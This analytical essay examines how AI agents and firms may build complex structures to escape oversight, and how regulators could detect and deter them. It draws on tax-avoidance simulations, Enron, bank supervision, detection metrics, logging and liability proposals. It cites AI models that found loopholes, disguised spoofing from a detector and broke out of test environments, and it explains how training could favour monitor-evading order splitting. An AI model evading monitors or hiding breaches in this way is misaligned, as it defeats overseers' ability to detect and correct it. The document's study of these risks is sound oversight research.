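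In a third version, every score sheet had to ignore one item, as an auditor with limited staff might. Schemes and audits then kept adapting to each other in cycles. A scheme that exploited the ignored item spread quickly, and the auditors took longer to respond. Hemberg and colleagues designed this version to produce such cycles, so it is more an illustration of how they can arise than proof that real tax enforcement works this way.

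In *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) replaced both sides with language models. One model planned transactions to reduce tax and suspicion, and the other wrote patterns to detect avoidance. The planner consistently found the same known scheme and some more effective variants, and the two sides again went through cycles. Because reducing suspicion was part of the planner's task, the result shows that a language model can search for less suspicious transactions, but not that it would do so if told only to save tax.

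A direct test of whether agents build complex structures to escape oversight would vary the monitoring and measure what the agents build. STEALTH comes closest to this test, but it did not measure what the agents built.

| Experiment | Could the system add structure? | Did being noticed lower its score? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | No | No | Income, tax and welfare |
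| Fratrič and colleagues | Yes, companies and licences | No | Profit after tax and use of each law |
| Liu and colleagues | Only in written plans | Partly, through the patches | Loopholes found and patches needed |
| Hemberg and colleagues | Transactions, but no new entities | Yes | Fitness of schemes and audits |

STEALTH's schemes could grow longer, but Hemberg and colleagues did not measure whether they did when auditors watched more closely. Extra transactions carried no penalty in themselves, so a long scheme might simply have picked up steps that did no harm. STEALTH also could not create partnerships. To study a deeper ownership chain, Hemberg and colleagues added two partnerships themselves, and the program then found a version of the scheme that worked in the new structure.

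### Selection without intent

These experiments strongly support the premise that agents optimise under rules that capture only part of what the rule-makers intended. Simulated workers, a search program and several language models all found gaps in the rules without anyone pointing them out, and in SocioHack, asking for a high score was enough to prompt this. The main doubt is how far results from simulators carry over to real institutions, where a plan can also fail because of courts, counterparties or errors in the plan itself.

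The evidence only partly supports the premise that agents can build evasive structures. Fratrič and colleagues' program designed a profitable group of companies once people had translated the law for it, and language models can draft workable tax strategies some of the time. But none of these systems had to run what it designed. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and breached other organisations' systems in mid-2026. The experiments on tax and regulation don't show whether an agent could maintain forty companies without giving itself away, and most of them used models that are already out of date.

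Evasive structure could spread even if no agent intended to hide. In STEALTH, it was enough that schemes varied, that fitness fell as the chance of an audit rose, and that auditors had a blind spot. A similar process could occur in AI training. Suppose a developer rewards a purchasing agent for low prices and deducts points for each rule breach that a monitor catches. If the agent sometimes splits an order among several companies for no particular reason, and the monitor misses more breaches in split orders, training will reinforce the splitting, even if the agent's reasoning never mentions the monitor.

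As in the payoff model, training produces added structure only if the structure hides breaches from the monitor and reduces reward by less than the penalties it avoids. If the monitor detects breaches in complex arrangements as well as in simple ones, training will favour whatever else the monitor misses, such as a plan that follows the wording of a patch but defeats its purpose.

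## Telling evasive structure from ordinary complexity

An overseer who finds forty companies where one would do still has to work out why they exist. The counterfactual test is whether the structure would be worth its cost if the overseer fully understood it. Suppose a structure costs C to run. It brings benefits B that would remain under full inspection, such as speed, limited liability or lower tax allowed by law, and benefits H that depend on the overseer not understanding it. An agent gains by building the structure if B + H exceeds C, and the structure is evasive if B alone does not exceed C.

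Suppose a structure costs 5 to maintain (C), and brings a benefit of 10 from hiding (H) and 2 from everything else (B). The test counts it as evasive. If B were 6, the test would not, even though most of the benefit would still come from hiding. The overseer should therefore apply the test to each layer as well as to the whole, since a group with a good reason for ten companies may have added thirty more without one. The test also requires H to be positive, so that it doesn't count dormant subsidiaries that hide nothing. Many firms keep these, though they aren't worth their fees, because nobody has closed them.

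### Enron, a bank and an AI workflow

The energy company Enron used special-purpose entities, which are companies set up for one deal or purpose. The form itself was ordinary. The Cato Institute points out that American companies have used structured finance to manage risk since the early 1970s. Enron could leave an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets, so an entity with $100 million in assets needed at least $3 million of outside money.

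In *Report of Investigation*, written for Enron's board, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) examined the company's deals. The most elaborate entities, called the Raptors, supposedly insured Enron against losses on its investments. In a simplified version, an entity promises to cover any fall in the value of Enron's shares in a start-up. The entity's main asset is $50 million of Enron's own stock, which Enron supplied. If the start-up shares lose $40 million, the entity owes Enron $40 million and Enron reports no loss, though it is collecting from itself. If Enron's stock halves at the same time, the entity has only $25 million to pay the $40 million it owes. Two of the Raptors ran short in this way in late 2000 and early 2001.

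The Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. An investor who understood them would have subtracted the $532 million, and Enron would have paid to run the entities without gaining anything. This makes them evasive, even though Enron had disclosed that the partnerships behind such deals existed, along with many facts about the transactions. Powers and colleagues called these disclosures "obtuse". Recognizing an evasive structure requires understanding what it does, and a published description may not be enough for that.

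Enron couldn't find an outside investor to supply the 3% for another entity, Chewco, financed it almost entirely with debt, and kept it off the balance sheet anyway. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether this was a mistake. When Enron and its auditor reviewed the deal closely in 2001, Chewco lost its off-balance-sheet treatment, and the correction added $711 million to Enron's reported debt for 1997.

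Whether a structure is worth building can depend on whose costs and benefits count. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran two of the partnerships and made at least $30 million from them, largely at Enron's expense. The board had approved this role but did not ask about the money until October 2001. A structure that was bad for Enron could still be worth building for Fastow, as long as the board did not look into what he was making from it.

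A bank group can have many companies for good reasons. Suppose a bank operates in thirty countries, and each country's licensing rules require a local subsidiary. Each subsidiary costs $2 million a year to run and lets the bank earn $10 million. The bank would keep all thirty even if every supervisor could see the whole group, so they count as ordinary complexity. If the group has ninety companies, the licensing rules account for only a third of them, and the overseer has to ask about the rest.

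Suppose an AI agent has to check 200 suppliers, at three minutes each. Working alone, it needs ten hours. Forty sub-agents with five suppliers each need fifteen minutes, plus a little time to combine the results. The split would be just as fast if a monitor read every message, which suggests that its purpose is speed rather than evasion. But suppose the agent then places orders through the forty sub-agents without telling them who the buyer is or that others are ordering the same thing. Withholding this information saves almost no time, so it needs another justification, such as protecting confidential data. The information the agent passes on at each hand-off may therefore be a better sign of whether the structure is evasive than the number of sub-agents.

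### Measures of structure

Overseers rarely know B, H and C, so they have to rely on things they can count, and the easiest is the number of entities. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, Enron formed 3,500 entities, including 441 in the Cayman Islands, but Powers and colleagues focused on about two dozen transactions involving three partnerships. Counting entities would have shown overseers that Enron was complicated, but not where to look. They would also miss the resin buyer's forty companies in a count until somebody connected them.

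Ownership chains show some of these connections. Researchers draw companies as points and ownership as lines between them. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (2017) builds a network in which value flows along these lines from companies to their owners. Hess and colleagues measured the length of a partnership's chain as the largest number of links that income crosses before it reaches someone who pays tax on it. They combined this length with nine other features, including the number of each type of owner, using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between groups as possible.

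The resulting score measures how groups differ, which need not match how likely they are to hide something. It also misses some of the hardest cases, because Hess and colleagues had to leave out networks with more than a million members, which they could not untangle with anonymised data. This removed about 2.2 million yearly partnership records, including a disproportionate number of the most complex.

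Circular ownership is easier to define. A program can follow a company's ownership links and flag the company if they lead back to it. *Circular ownership and financial crime* (Jofre, 2022) tested this on 529 gambling companies in Malta, where the law forbids a company to own shares in its owner. Ten had circular ownership, and four of those (40%) had faced enforcement action, compared with 11% of the whole sample. But the flag missed 54 of the 58 companies that had faced enforcement. The study is a draft, and with only ten flagged companies, the 40% could easily be due to chance.

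Supervisors of the largest banks measure complexity differently. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, looks at three amounts: privately negotiated derivatives, certain securities that the bank trades or may sell, and assets so hard to price that the bank relies on its own estimates. For each amount, it calculates the bank's share of the total across a sample of large banks, then averages the three shares. A bank with shares of 6%, 3% and 3% would score 4%. The score helps show how hard the bank would be to wind up in a crisis. But it would stay the same if the bank moved its derivatives from one subsidiary into a hundred, so it is little help in detecting evasive structure.

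A small shop with four holding companies above it would stand out, while an oil company with the same ownership chain might not. *Money laundering and the detection of bad companies* (Jofre, Bosisio and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares about 3 million European companies with others of similar size in the same sector. It counts the steps from each company to its ultimate owners and sorts the companies in each peer group into five risk classes. *Analyzing Worldwide Corporate Opacity* (2024) applies similar measures to more than 100 million firms in over 130 countries.

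Comparison with peers is unreliable if the peers are hiding things too, and it penalises an honest firm with a new kind of structure. An agent that knows the baseline can also copy it. Jofre and colleagues followed only shareholdings above 10%, so an owner who used eleven nominees with about 9% each would drop out of the ownership chain.

The measure closest to the counterfactual test is whether structure changes when oversight changes but the business does not. Suppose a new register makes the owners of some companies visible. Groups covered by it shrink from an average of 16 companies to 11, while similar groups outside it shrink from 16 to 15. The register's estimated effect is a reduction of four companies per group, which suggests that those four were useful only while their owners were hidden. Deposits in tax havens responded somewhat similarly when information treaties came into force,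 although most of the money that moved went to another haven.

Timing can provide similar evidence within one firm. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to Fastow's partnerships, and bought back five after the reporting period closed. Powers and colleagues accept that some of the repurchases may have had innocent explanations. More generally, a change in oversight often comes with a change in the rules, and a firm may reorganise openly to get the lighter treatment. A before-and-after comparison is most convincing when the only change is in what the overseer can see.

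### The cost of false alarms

Even a good measure produces many false alarms if evasive structures are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 complex structures are evasive, and the measure correctly classifies 90% of the evasive structures and 90% of the ordinary ones. It would flag 180 evasive structures and 980 ordinary ones, so about 84% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
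|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The flag raises 980 false alarms, and only 15.5% of the structures it flags are evasive. Still, an inspector who picked structures at random would need to examine about fifty to find an evasive one, while an inspector using the flag would need to examine six or seven. A flag therefore justifies asking the owners about a structure, but is not enough to justify punishing them.

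Adding a second flag that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first's would leave 162 evasive structures and 98 ordinary ones, so 62% of those left would be evasive. But two flags that are both based on long ownership chains will tend to be wrong about the same structures. Combining a chain measure with a different kind of evidence, such as shared bank signatures or orders delivered to one address, should work better.

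Real base rates can be much lower than 2%. In Jofre and colleagues' data, only 0.087% of companies had faced enforcement action. One of their models, which used three indicators of opacity together with country and sector, correctly identified 68% of those companies and cleared 73% of the others. About 72% of its alarms were right in the test sample, which had equal numbers of companies with and without enforcement action. Applied at the same rates to all 3 million companies, the model would identify about 1,800 that had faced enforcement and flag about 830,000 that had not, or more than 450 false alarms for each correct one. Some of the 830,000 may be offenders whom nobody has caught, but no agency could investigate them all.

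### AI on the overseer's side

The IRS has used AI to help choose which large partnerships to audit. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reports that a model analysed 282,884 returns for 2021 and picked out 1,617 of the largest. Staff then selected 150 of those, and nearly all of the 82 partnerships chosen for audit came from that group.

Early results show no change in 92% of completed audits, but that share will probably fall as more audits finish. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (TIGTA, 2025) reports the IRS's explanation that audits that find nothing tend to finish sooner. If all 46 unfinished audits led to a change, the share without one would fall to 40%, though it will probably end up higher. The share is also an imperfect measure of success. In a pilot on individual taxpayers, another IRS model increased both the tax assessed per hour of audit work and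 the proportion of audits that changed nothing.

The IRS's model for medium-sized companies estimates what each line of a return should be from the other lines, compares this with what the company reported, and gives large differences a higher risk score. Because it learns from current returns rather than past audits, it could flag an unfamiliar scheme. But an unusual number may be correct, and the model would miss a group whose returns all look ordinary. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had no adequate process for checking whether its models did better than the methods they replaced. Auditing some partnerships chosen at random would provide a comparison.

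Review procedures can also create gaps in oversight. The IRS ran the partnership model only once, so it left out 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. TIGTA warned that this gave large partnerships an opportunity to evade a layer of review, and the IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year. Doing so requires staff, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that staff cuts had left the IRS with too few skilled employees to support or develop its AI tools.

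PYMNTS reports that Britain's FCA, which handles a billion rows of wholesale market data a day, is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring those markets. At that volume, wrongly flagging even one row in a million would raise a thousand false alarms daily. An agent could do the first round of checking, which would greatly reduce the staff time needed to use an error-prone flag.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of monitoring for AI in finance. A module beside each model would monitor its behaviour and could intervene within milliseconds. The firm would combine signals from all its models, regulators would run agents that look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the results.

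Their case study is *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them, to move the price. A trader might place large buy orders so that demand looks strong, sell at the higher price, and then cancel the buy orders. In one earlier experiment they discuss, a trading agent rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing on its own. In another, a model learned to spoof and to disguise it as market making, the ordinary practice of offering to buy and sell. When the researchers trained a detector against that model, the model could eventually avoid detection only by making markets without spoofing.

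This is encouraging, because the model complied under pressure from a detector, whereas in STEALTH the tax schemes and audits kept adapting to each other. The difference may be that this detector had access to everything the model did. If one agent places the false orders and another makes the sale, a module monitoring either agent covers only half the scheme. For this reason, Kurshan and colleagues want the firm's own layer to combine its order flow, and the regulators' layer to do the same across firms.

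The four layers were not built or tested together. Regulators would receive anonymised data, but if anonymising removes whatever shows that agents at several firms work for the same client, the regulators' layer will miss the connection it is meant to find. Replacing each client's name with a code that stays the same across firms would preserve that connection.

### Identifiers and activity records

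An identifier for an AI agent would supply the missing link directly. A useful one would record the person or company the agent acts for, the agent that created it, the model it runs on and what it has permission to do. The competition authority would then have the thin identity that Arbel and colleagues describe, and could sort the forty resin orders by client. Recording which agent created which would also produce a family tree, and an overseer could compare its length with those of similar workflows.

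Identifiers don't show what the agents did, so an overseer also needs an activity record that lists each action and hand-off, including the instructions and information that one agent passed to another. With this record, an investigator could reconstruct the work of a sub-agent that existed for only a few minutes, or follow a customer's details through three agents that each stayed within its permissions.

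The record is reliable only if the agent can't edit it. Kurshan and colleagues propose logs that nobody can alter and signed statements that auditors can verify. A common way to reveal tampering is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, so someone else who holds a copy of the latest code can detect the change. This protects what is in the log, but it can't show that the agent logged everything. The system that executes payments and messages should therefore write the record, not the agent that requests them.

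Identifiers have the same weakness as company registers. A buyer could register its agents under forty nominees, and an agent running on private machines might carry no identifier. Complete records can also be too long to read, so they are most useful when an overseer can search them automatically. Even so, identifiers force a buyer that could otherwise hide behind forty true reports to make forty false statements about whom its agents work for, any of which could give it away.

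### An experiment on AI agents

The experiments on AI systems under taxes and regulations did not directly test for evasive structure. A direct test would keep the task the same, vary the monitoring and count what the agents build.

For example, researchers could have an agent buy 10,000 tonnes of resin in a simulated market and score it on the money it saves, minus its costs and any penalties. The agent could register companies, open accounts and create sub-agents for a small fee each, but a rule would forbid any buyer from acquiring more than 30% of the supply. Breaking the rule would bring a large discount in half the runs and no discount in the other half. The researchers would randomly assign each run to have no monitor, a monitor that checks each company separately, or one that sees the whole group. The penalty for a detected breach would be the same in every run.

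If the agents build structure to escape the monitor, the average number of companies might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No monitor | Checks each company | Sees the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule pays | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Breaking the rule does not pay | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Checking each company adds seven companies when there is something to hide and one when there is not, so an estimated six companies are evasive structure. The bottom row is needed because agents may respond to monitoring for innocent reasons, such as keeping separate records for the inspector. If there were still nine companies when the monitor could see the whole group, evasion would be a poor explanation.

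The researchers should also count the steps between the original instruction and each purchase, the hand-offs between agents, and the relevant facts that each hand-off leaves out. To measure monitorability directly, they could then give inspectors the records and a fixed amount of time, and see how often the inspectors notice the breach. Dividing the same purchases among one, two, five and ten companies would show how much each layer lowers the chance of detection. A measured value could then replace the factor of 0.7 in the payoff model.

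Researchers could distinguish deliberate complexity from complexity favored by training by varying what the agents know. If an agent that has not been trained under the monitor adds companies only after reading about it, the agent is probably responding to it on purpose. If agents never learn that the monitor exists but add more companies after many rounds of training under it, selection is the better explanation.

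The experiment would need to be fairly large because the results vary by chance. If the number of companies typically varies by about four from one run to the next, the researchers would need roughly 126 runs in each cell of the table to have an 80% chance of detecting two extra companies, which is easy in a simulation. A harder problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would at work, or build companies merely because the option is there. Including many other tools would make that option less conspicuous, and the runs in which agents gain nothing by breaking the rule would show how many companies they build anyway.

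## Rules and incentives that deter evasive structure

In the payoff model, a rule can make the resin buyer's forty companies unprofitable by raising the cost of each company (c), the chance that the authority connects them (p) or the penalty for the breach (F), or by reducing the gain from cornering the market (G). Lawmakers have tried to change all four for banks and taxpayers, often after a scandal, and the results suggest what might work on AI agents.

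### Making opaque structure expensive

The European Union responded to BCCI with Directive 95/26/EC (1995). The directive allows a supervisor to license a bank, insurer or investment firm only if the firm's close links to other companies and people do not prevent effective supervision. A close link means control or a stake of at least 20%. The firm must also have its head office in the country where it is registered, which rules out a bank registered in Luxembourg and run from London. Auditors must report serious breaches to the supervisor.

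A supervisor who cannot understand a group's structure therefore has grounds to refuse a licence without evidence of wrongdoing. Extra companies cost the group little until the structure becomes too complex to follow, and then the group may lose its whole business. If a licence is worth $50 million a year, a structure that saves $5 million is not worth more than a 10% risk of losing it. It is hard to know how often the directive has deterred complex structures, because a group that quietly simplifies its ownership before applying leaves no record of the change.

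American regulators have used a similar power publicly. Since the 2008 crisis, large banks have had to file "living wills", plans for winding them up in an orderly way. In December 2016 regulators decided that Wells Fargo's plan still lacked, among other things, adequate criteria for simplifying its corporate structure. They barred the bank from buying non-bank companies or setting up new international banking entities. Wells Fargo revised the plan, and the regulators lifted the ban the following April. The pressure quickly produced better criteria, though having such criteria does not by itself make a bank simpler.

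Regulators can also require more capital from more complex firms. The world's largest banks must hold a capital surcharge that depends on a score, and a fifth of that score comes from the Basel Committee's measure of complexity. The surcharge rises in steps, so a small drop in the score can greatly reduce the capital required. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 431 points, just above a step at 430. It holds 6% of the derivatives in the sample of large banks. If it cuts its derivatives by about 5%, its complexity measure falls by 10 points and its total score by 2. Its surcharge then falls by half a percentage point, or $5 billion of capital.

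The score mostly uses year-end figures. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found that large banks cut back several of the measured activities at year end, and cut more when they had more to gain. In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (2020), Berry, Khan and Rezende found that the largest American banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter mainly by reducing derivatives. These banks clearly respond to a capital surcharge on complexity, but part of their response lasts only until the measurement is over.

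Measuring the average over the year would remove most of the benefit of a brief cut. Some evidence that averaging works comes from the market for repos, the short-term loans that Lehman disguised as sales. *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015) found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from one American repo market at the end of each quarter. Many of them reported their leverage as of that day, while American banks reported averages and did not show the same pattern. The Federal Reserve in 2023 and the Basel Committee in 2024 proposed using averages for the surcharge as well.

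### Seeing the group as one

When layers cost almost nothing, an agent can keep adding them to reduce the chance of detection, unless something guarantees a minimum chance. In the earlier example, the agent gained 100 from a breach and faced a penalty of 500. If the authority picks one group in four at random, inspects it as a whole and always finds the breach, the expected penalty is at least 125, which exceeds the gain, however many companies the agent sets up. Any inspection rate above 20% would be enough. A guaranteed minimum also makes heavier penalties more useful, because the agent can't escape them by hiding better. At the audit rate for large American partnerships, which is below 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed a thousand times the gain.

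Bank supervisors examine a group as a whole by combining its companies' accounts, which they call consolidated supervision. Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and invests all of it in a subsidiary, which counts the same money as its own capital. Under an 8% requirement, each appears to have enough capital to support $100 million of loans. If both lend that much, the consolidated accounts show $8 million of capital behind $200 million of loans, or 4%. After BCCI collapsed, the Basel Committee's 1992 minimum standards called for every international bank to have a home supervisor that oversees it on a consolidated basis, and allowed host countries to restrict or refuse banks without such a supervisor.

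The weak point of consolidated supervision is deciding which companies it covers. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. The financial regulator supervised the bank Wirecard owned, but the authorities had classed the parent as a technology company, so bank supervision did not cover the whole group. An AI-run business could fall outside consolidated supervision for the same reason.

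A supervisor can also get help from the people who build structures. The EU directive DAC6 (2018) requires advisers to report cross-border tax arrangements that have certain "hallmarks", generally within thirty days. One hallmark is a fee that depends on the tax saved. Another, which closely resembles evasive structure, is a chain of ownership that runs through foreign companies with no real staff, premises or activity and makes the true owners unidentifiable. Many hallmarks trigger the duty to report only if saving tax was a main benefit, but this one applies regardless of the tax motive. It can therefore cover selected complexity, which the American offence of structuring would miss.

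When advisers must report schemes, each added layer that needs another adviser raises the risk of exposure. If each adviser has an independent 10% chance of filing a report, the authority has a 41% chance of learning about a scheme that involves five. Lawyers protected by professional secrecy are the main exception to the duty to report. If an agent designs the structure without advisers, that duty falls on the taxpayer, who has the most reason to stay silent.

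Britain has required similar reports since 2004. According to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012), promoters had disclosed more than 2,200 schemes, and the tax authority said changes in the law had closed off over £12 billion of avoidance opportunities. But promoters were still disclosing more than a hundred new schemes a year, and the authority had a backlog of 41,000 open cases. Disclosure helped lawmakers close gaps, but inspectors still didn't have time to deal with everyone who had used them.

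### Penalties that depend on disclosure

American courts have long disregarded tax structures that have no purpose except to save tax. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory set up a company, passed valuable shares through it to herself and dissolved it within a week, so that the shares would not count as a dividend. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that the company made no difference to the tax she owed. The *economic substance* doctrine developed from such cases, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

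A taxpayer who fails the test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. The lower rate is meant to encourage disclosure, but disclosure also raises the risk of a challenge. Suppose a scheme saves $10 million in tax. If the IRS defeats it, the taxpayer owes $12 million with disclosure and $14 million without. If the chance of defeat is 10% when the scheme is hidden and 30% when it is disclosed, the expected gain is $8.6 million from hiding it and $6.4 million from disclosing it. Disclosure leaves the taxpayer better off only if it increases the chance of defeat by less than a sixth, which here means from 10% to less than about 11.7%.

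This incentive might work on a large company that expects an audit every year, but it will have little effect on partnerships that are almost never audited. In the example, the penalty for hiding would have to reach 260% of the tax to make disclosure the better choice.

The doctrine also leaves honest taxpayers unsure when it applies, and good faith is no defence against the penalty. Partly for that reason, the IRS used it sparingly. From 2011 to 2022, examiners generally needed a senior executive's approval to apply it.

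### Rules with fewer gaps

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012) that regulators should not answer complexity with more complexity. Their example is a dog, which can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. The first Basel agreement on bank capital was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616. They compared about a hundred large banks as they stood just before the 2008 crisis. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by assets, helped predict which banks would fail, while the official ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk, did not.

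One explanation for why simple rules can work better than detailed models is that detailed models fit past data too closely and then fail when conditions change. Simple rules also have fewer boundaries between categories, so an agent has fewer places to look for gaps like those that made liquidity guarantees and Repo 105 possible.

The main objection to crude rules is that banks can arbitrage them too. If a bank needs $4 of capital for every $100 of assets, whatever they are, it has a reason to swap safe government bonds for risky loans. Regulators now generally apply both this leverage rule and a risk-based rule, and make the bank meet the higher requirement. The bank can still take some extra risk without extra capital. Suppose the risk-based rule requires 8% for loans and nothing for bonds. A bank with $100 of bonds needs $4 under the leverage rule, and its requirement rises only if it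 moves more than half the money into loans.

Choi, Holcomb and Morgan found in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (2020) that American banks subject to a new leverage rule shifted towards riskier securities more than comparable banks did, although their overall risk did not appear to rise. A simple rule therefore works better as a backstop to a detailed one than as a replacement for it.

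### Who pays when an agent breaks the rules

The penalty F deters only if it falls on someone who can change what happens. Markovic reports that California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, so a victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

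The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view. In September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it, and said that it was too early for new laws and that "audit trails tell the real story". The columnist Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, interprets this as creating a de facto standard, under which firms will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and within what limits. The FTC has not made this a rule. If regulators did count missing logs against a firm, they would weaken firms' incentive, described by Reed and colleagues, to monitor little and plead ignorance.

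Criminal law is harder to apply to autonomous agents. In Senate testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the main American hacking statute applies to a person who *intentionally* accesses a computer. If an agent breaks in while doing an ordinary task, there may be no such person.

Two proposals for companies run by AI agents address this problem differently. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want natural persons to stay in control of AI systems. According to Markovic, they would require every company that registers or does business in a country to name at least one person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. Developers of agents whose reasoning people can't read would bear more of the liability for harm.

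Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI agents. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, so it would have something to lose. The owner would give an AI manager a digital key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as one to make purchases of up to $100. Each action would carry a signature that could be traced through these permissions to the company and its owner. The law would treat every signed action as the company's own, so the company could not claim that a subagent had exceeded its role.

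Arbel and colleagues expect fines to deter agents because almost any goal requires money and computing power. A fine takes some of these away, so a manager that plans ahead will avoid breaches and guard its keys. They assume only that the agent recognises it can achieve less with fewer resources, not that it fears anything. Companies whose managers fail to recognise this should lose their money and disappear.

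The main question is whether taking a company's money is enough of a deterrent, or whether deterrence requires a person who can lose a fortune or go to prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI systems lack the body and feelings that give human punishments their force. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues the opposite, using Walmart as an example. When an employee goes rogue, the law holds the employee liable, and not necessarily the shareholders, because the employee knows the plan and can prevent the harm by not carrying it out.

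A company can lose no more than it owns. If it would gain 100 from a breach and the chance of detection is 40%, it must have at least 250 to lose for a fine to deter it. If it has only 50, its expected loss is at most 20 however large the fine, so the breach is still profitable. An owner can keep a company's assets this low by regularly taking out the profits or by dividing the business.

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, but expect courts to pursue those who leave a company with too little capital or use it for fraud. They cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which shows how hard it can be to hold such owners liable. A man run down by a New York taxi sued its owner, who held his cabs through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that too little capital was not by itself enough to make the owner personally liable.

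Fines spare companies that hide their breaches well, so selection meant to produce law-abiding companies can also produce selected complexity. The agents may also not respond to fines as planned, since heavier penalties did little to reduce the loopholes that trained models found in SocioHack.

Evidence from human managers supports personal liability. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England bankers in the 1860s and 1870s, when managers could be personally liable for a bank's losses. New marriage laws had protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws, and so had less of their household's wealth at risk, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

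Those bankers, however, made the decisions themselves. Suppose one person is responsible for a thousand AI-run companies that each make a hundred decisions a day. In an eight-hour day, that person would have 0.3 seconds for each decision. They have no real control and are closer to a nominee, whom a group can hire and replace.

Holding a person liable still looks like the better deterrent to evasive structure. The owner, who also keeps the profit, may be unable to foresee a single bad decision by an agent, but can easily count forty companies and ask what they are for. Holding the company liable is more useful for harms that no human could reasonably have prevented. The two could work together, because an A-corp must already have an identifiable human owner, and lawmakers could remove that owner's protection for breaches that depend on splitting the business. Arbel and colleagues accept that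 owners might need to bear more liability if experience shows that the ordinary rules are too weak.

Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, raises a different objection to the A-corp. An AI that runs a company would in effect acquire the company's legal rights, which in the United States include the right to spend money to influence elections. Kane's cycle of regulation and avoidance also included lobbying, and a company with assets to protect could use those assets to weaken the rules it operates under.

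### Registries and licences for agents

Both sides want a public registry of agents or the companies they run. Hoel and Aguirre propose giving each agent an identifier, similar to a licence plate, that links it to a human supervisor. Arbel and colleagues would record each A-corp's owner and public key, a code that anyone can use to check the company's signature. A bank could confirm within a fraction of a second that an agent works for a given company and may spend up to $10,000. As with a credit card, the bank or seller would not ordinarily learn the owner's name, but an investigator could.

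Arbel and colleagues think that firms won't adopt this widely enough by choice. Pedestrians can't choose which company's vehicle hits them, and some buyers and sellers prefer not to know each other's identities. They would therefore require agents to show their credentials and the businesses that deal with them to check those credentials. A business that failed to check could share the liability. This would make banks and suppliers act as inspectors, much as DAC6 does with advisers. The requirement would also reach companies that had registered abroad to avoid stricter rules. LoPucki doubted that any one country could keep software from running companies, but a company can move its registration more easily than it can replace its access to American customers and computing power.

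A registry does not by itself prevent fragmentation. Arbel and colleagues argue that registration and capital requirements would make it expensive to create many A-corps, and that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T would gain little from doing so, whereas the resin buyer reduces its expected penalty by adding companies. It would stop only if the capital and fees for each company exceeded that reduction. A more direct solution would be to list every company under its ultimate owner and treat the forty buyers as one under the competition rules.

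*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes that an entity remain dormant unless its chain of control can be traced to a natural person or another accountable party, whether the chain consists of shell companies or machines. This resembles the licensing rule in the post-BCCI directive, since the owner has to make the structure transparent before the entity can do business.

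Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give AI agents an incentive to behave well. One possibility is to let agents trade only on approved platforms, which would record every transaction and could exclude an agent that broke the rules. Another is to license agents for particular kinds of work, as governments do with doctors and brokers. Losing access to a market could cost an agent far more than a fine, which can take no more than the assets of one company. These sanctions work only if the agent can't return under a new name.

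Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which some machines copy themselves faster than others, and the market can't reliably tell them from machines that work as intended. The faster-copying machines take over, and eventually the economy produces nothing for people to consume. The result is extreme, but it suggests why a licence would have to cover both an agent and its copies.

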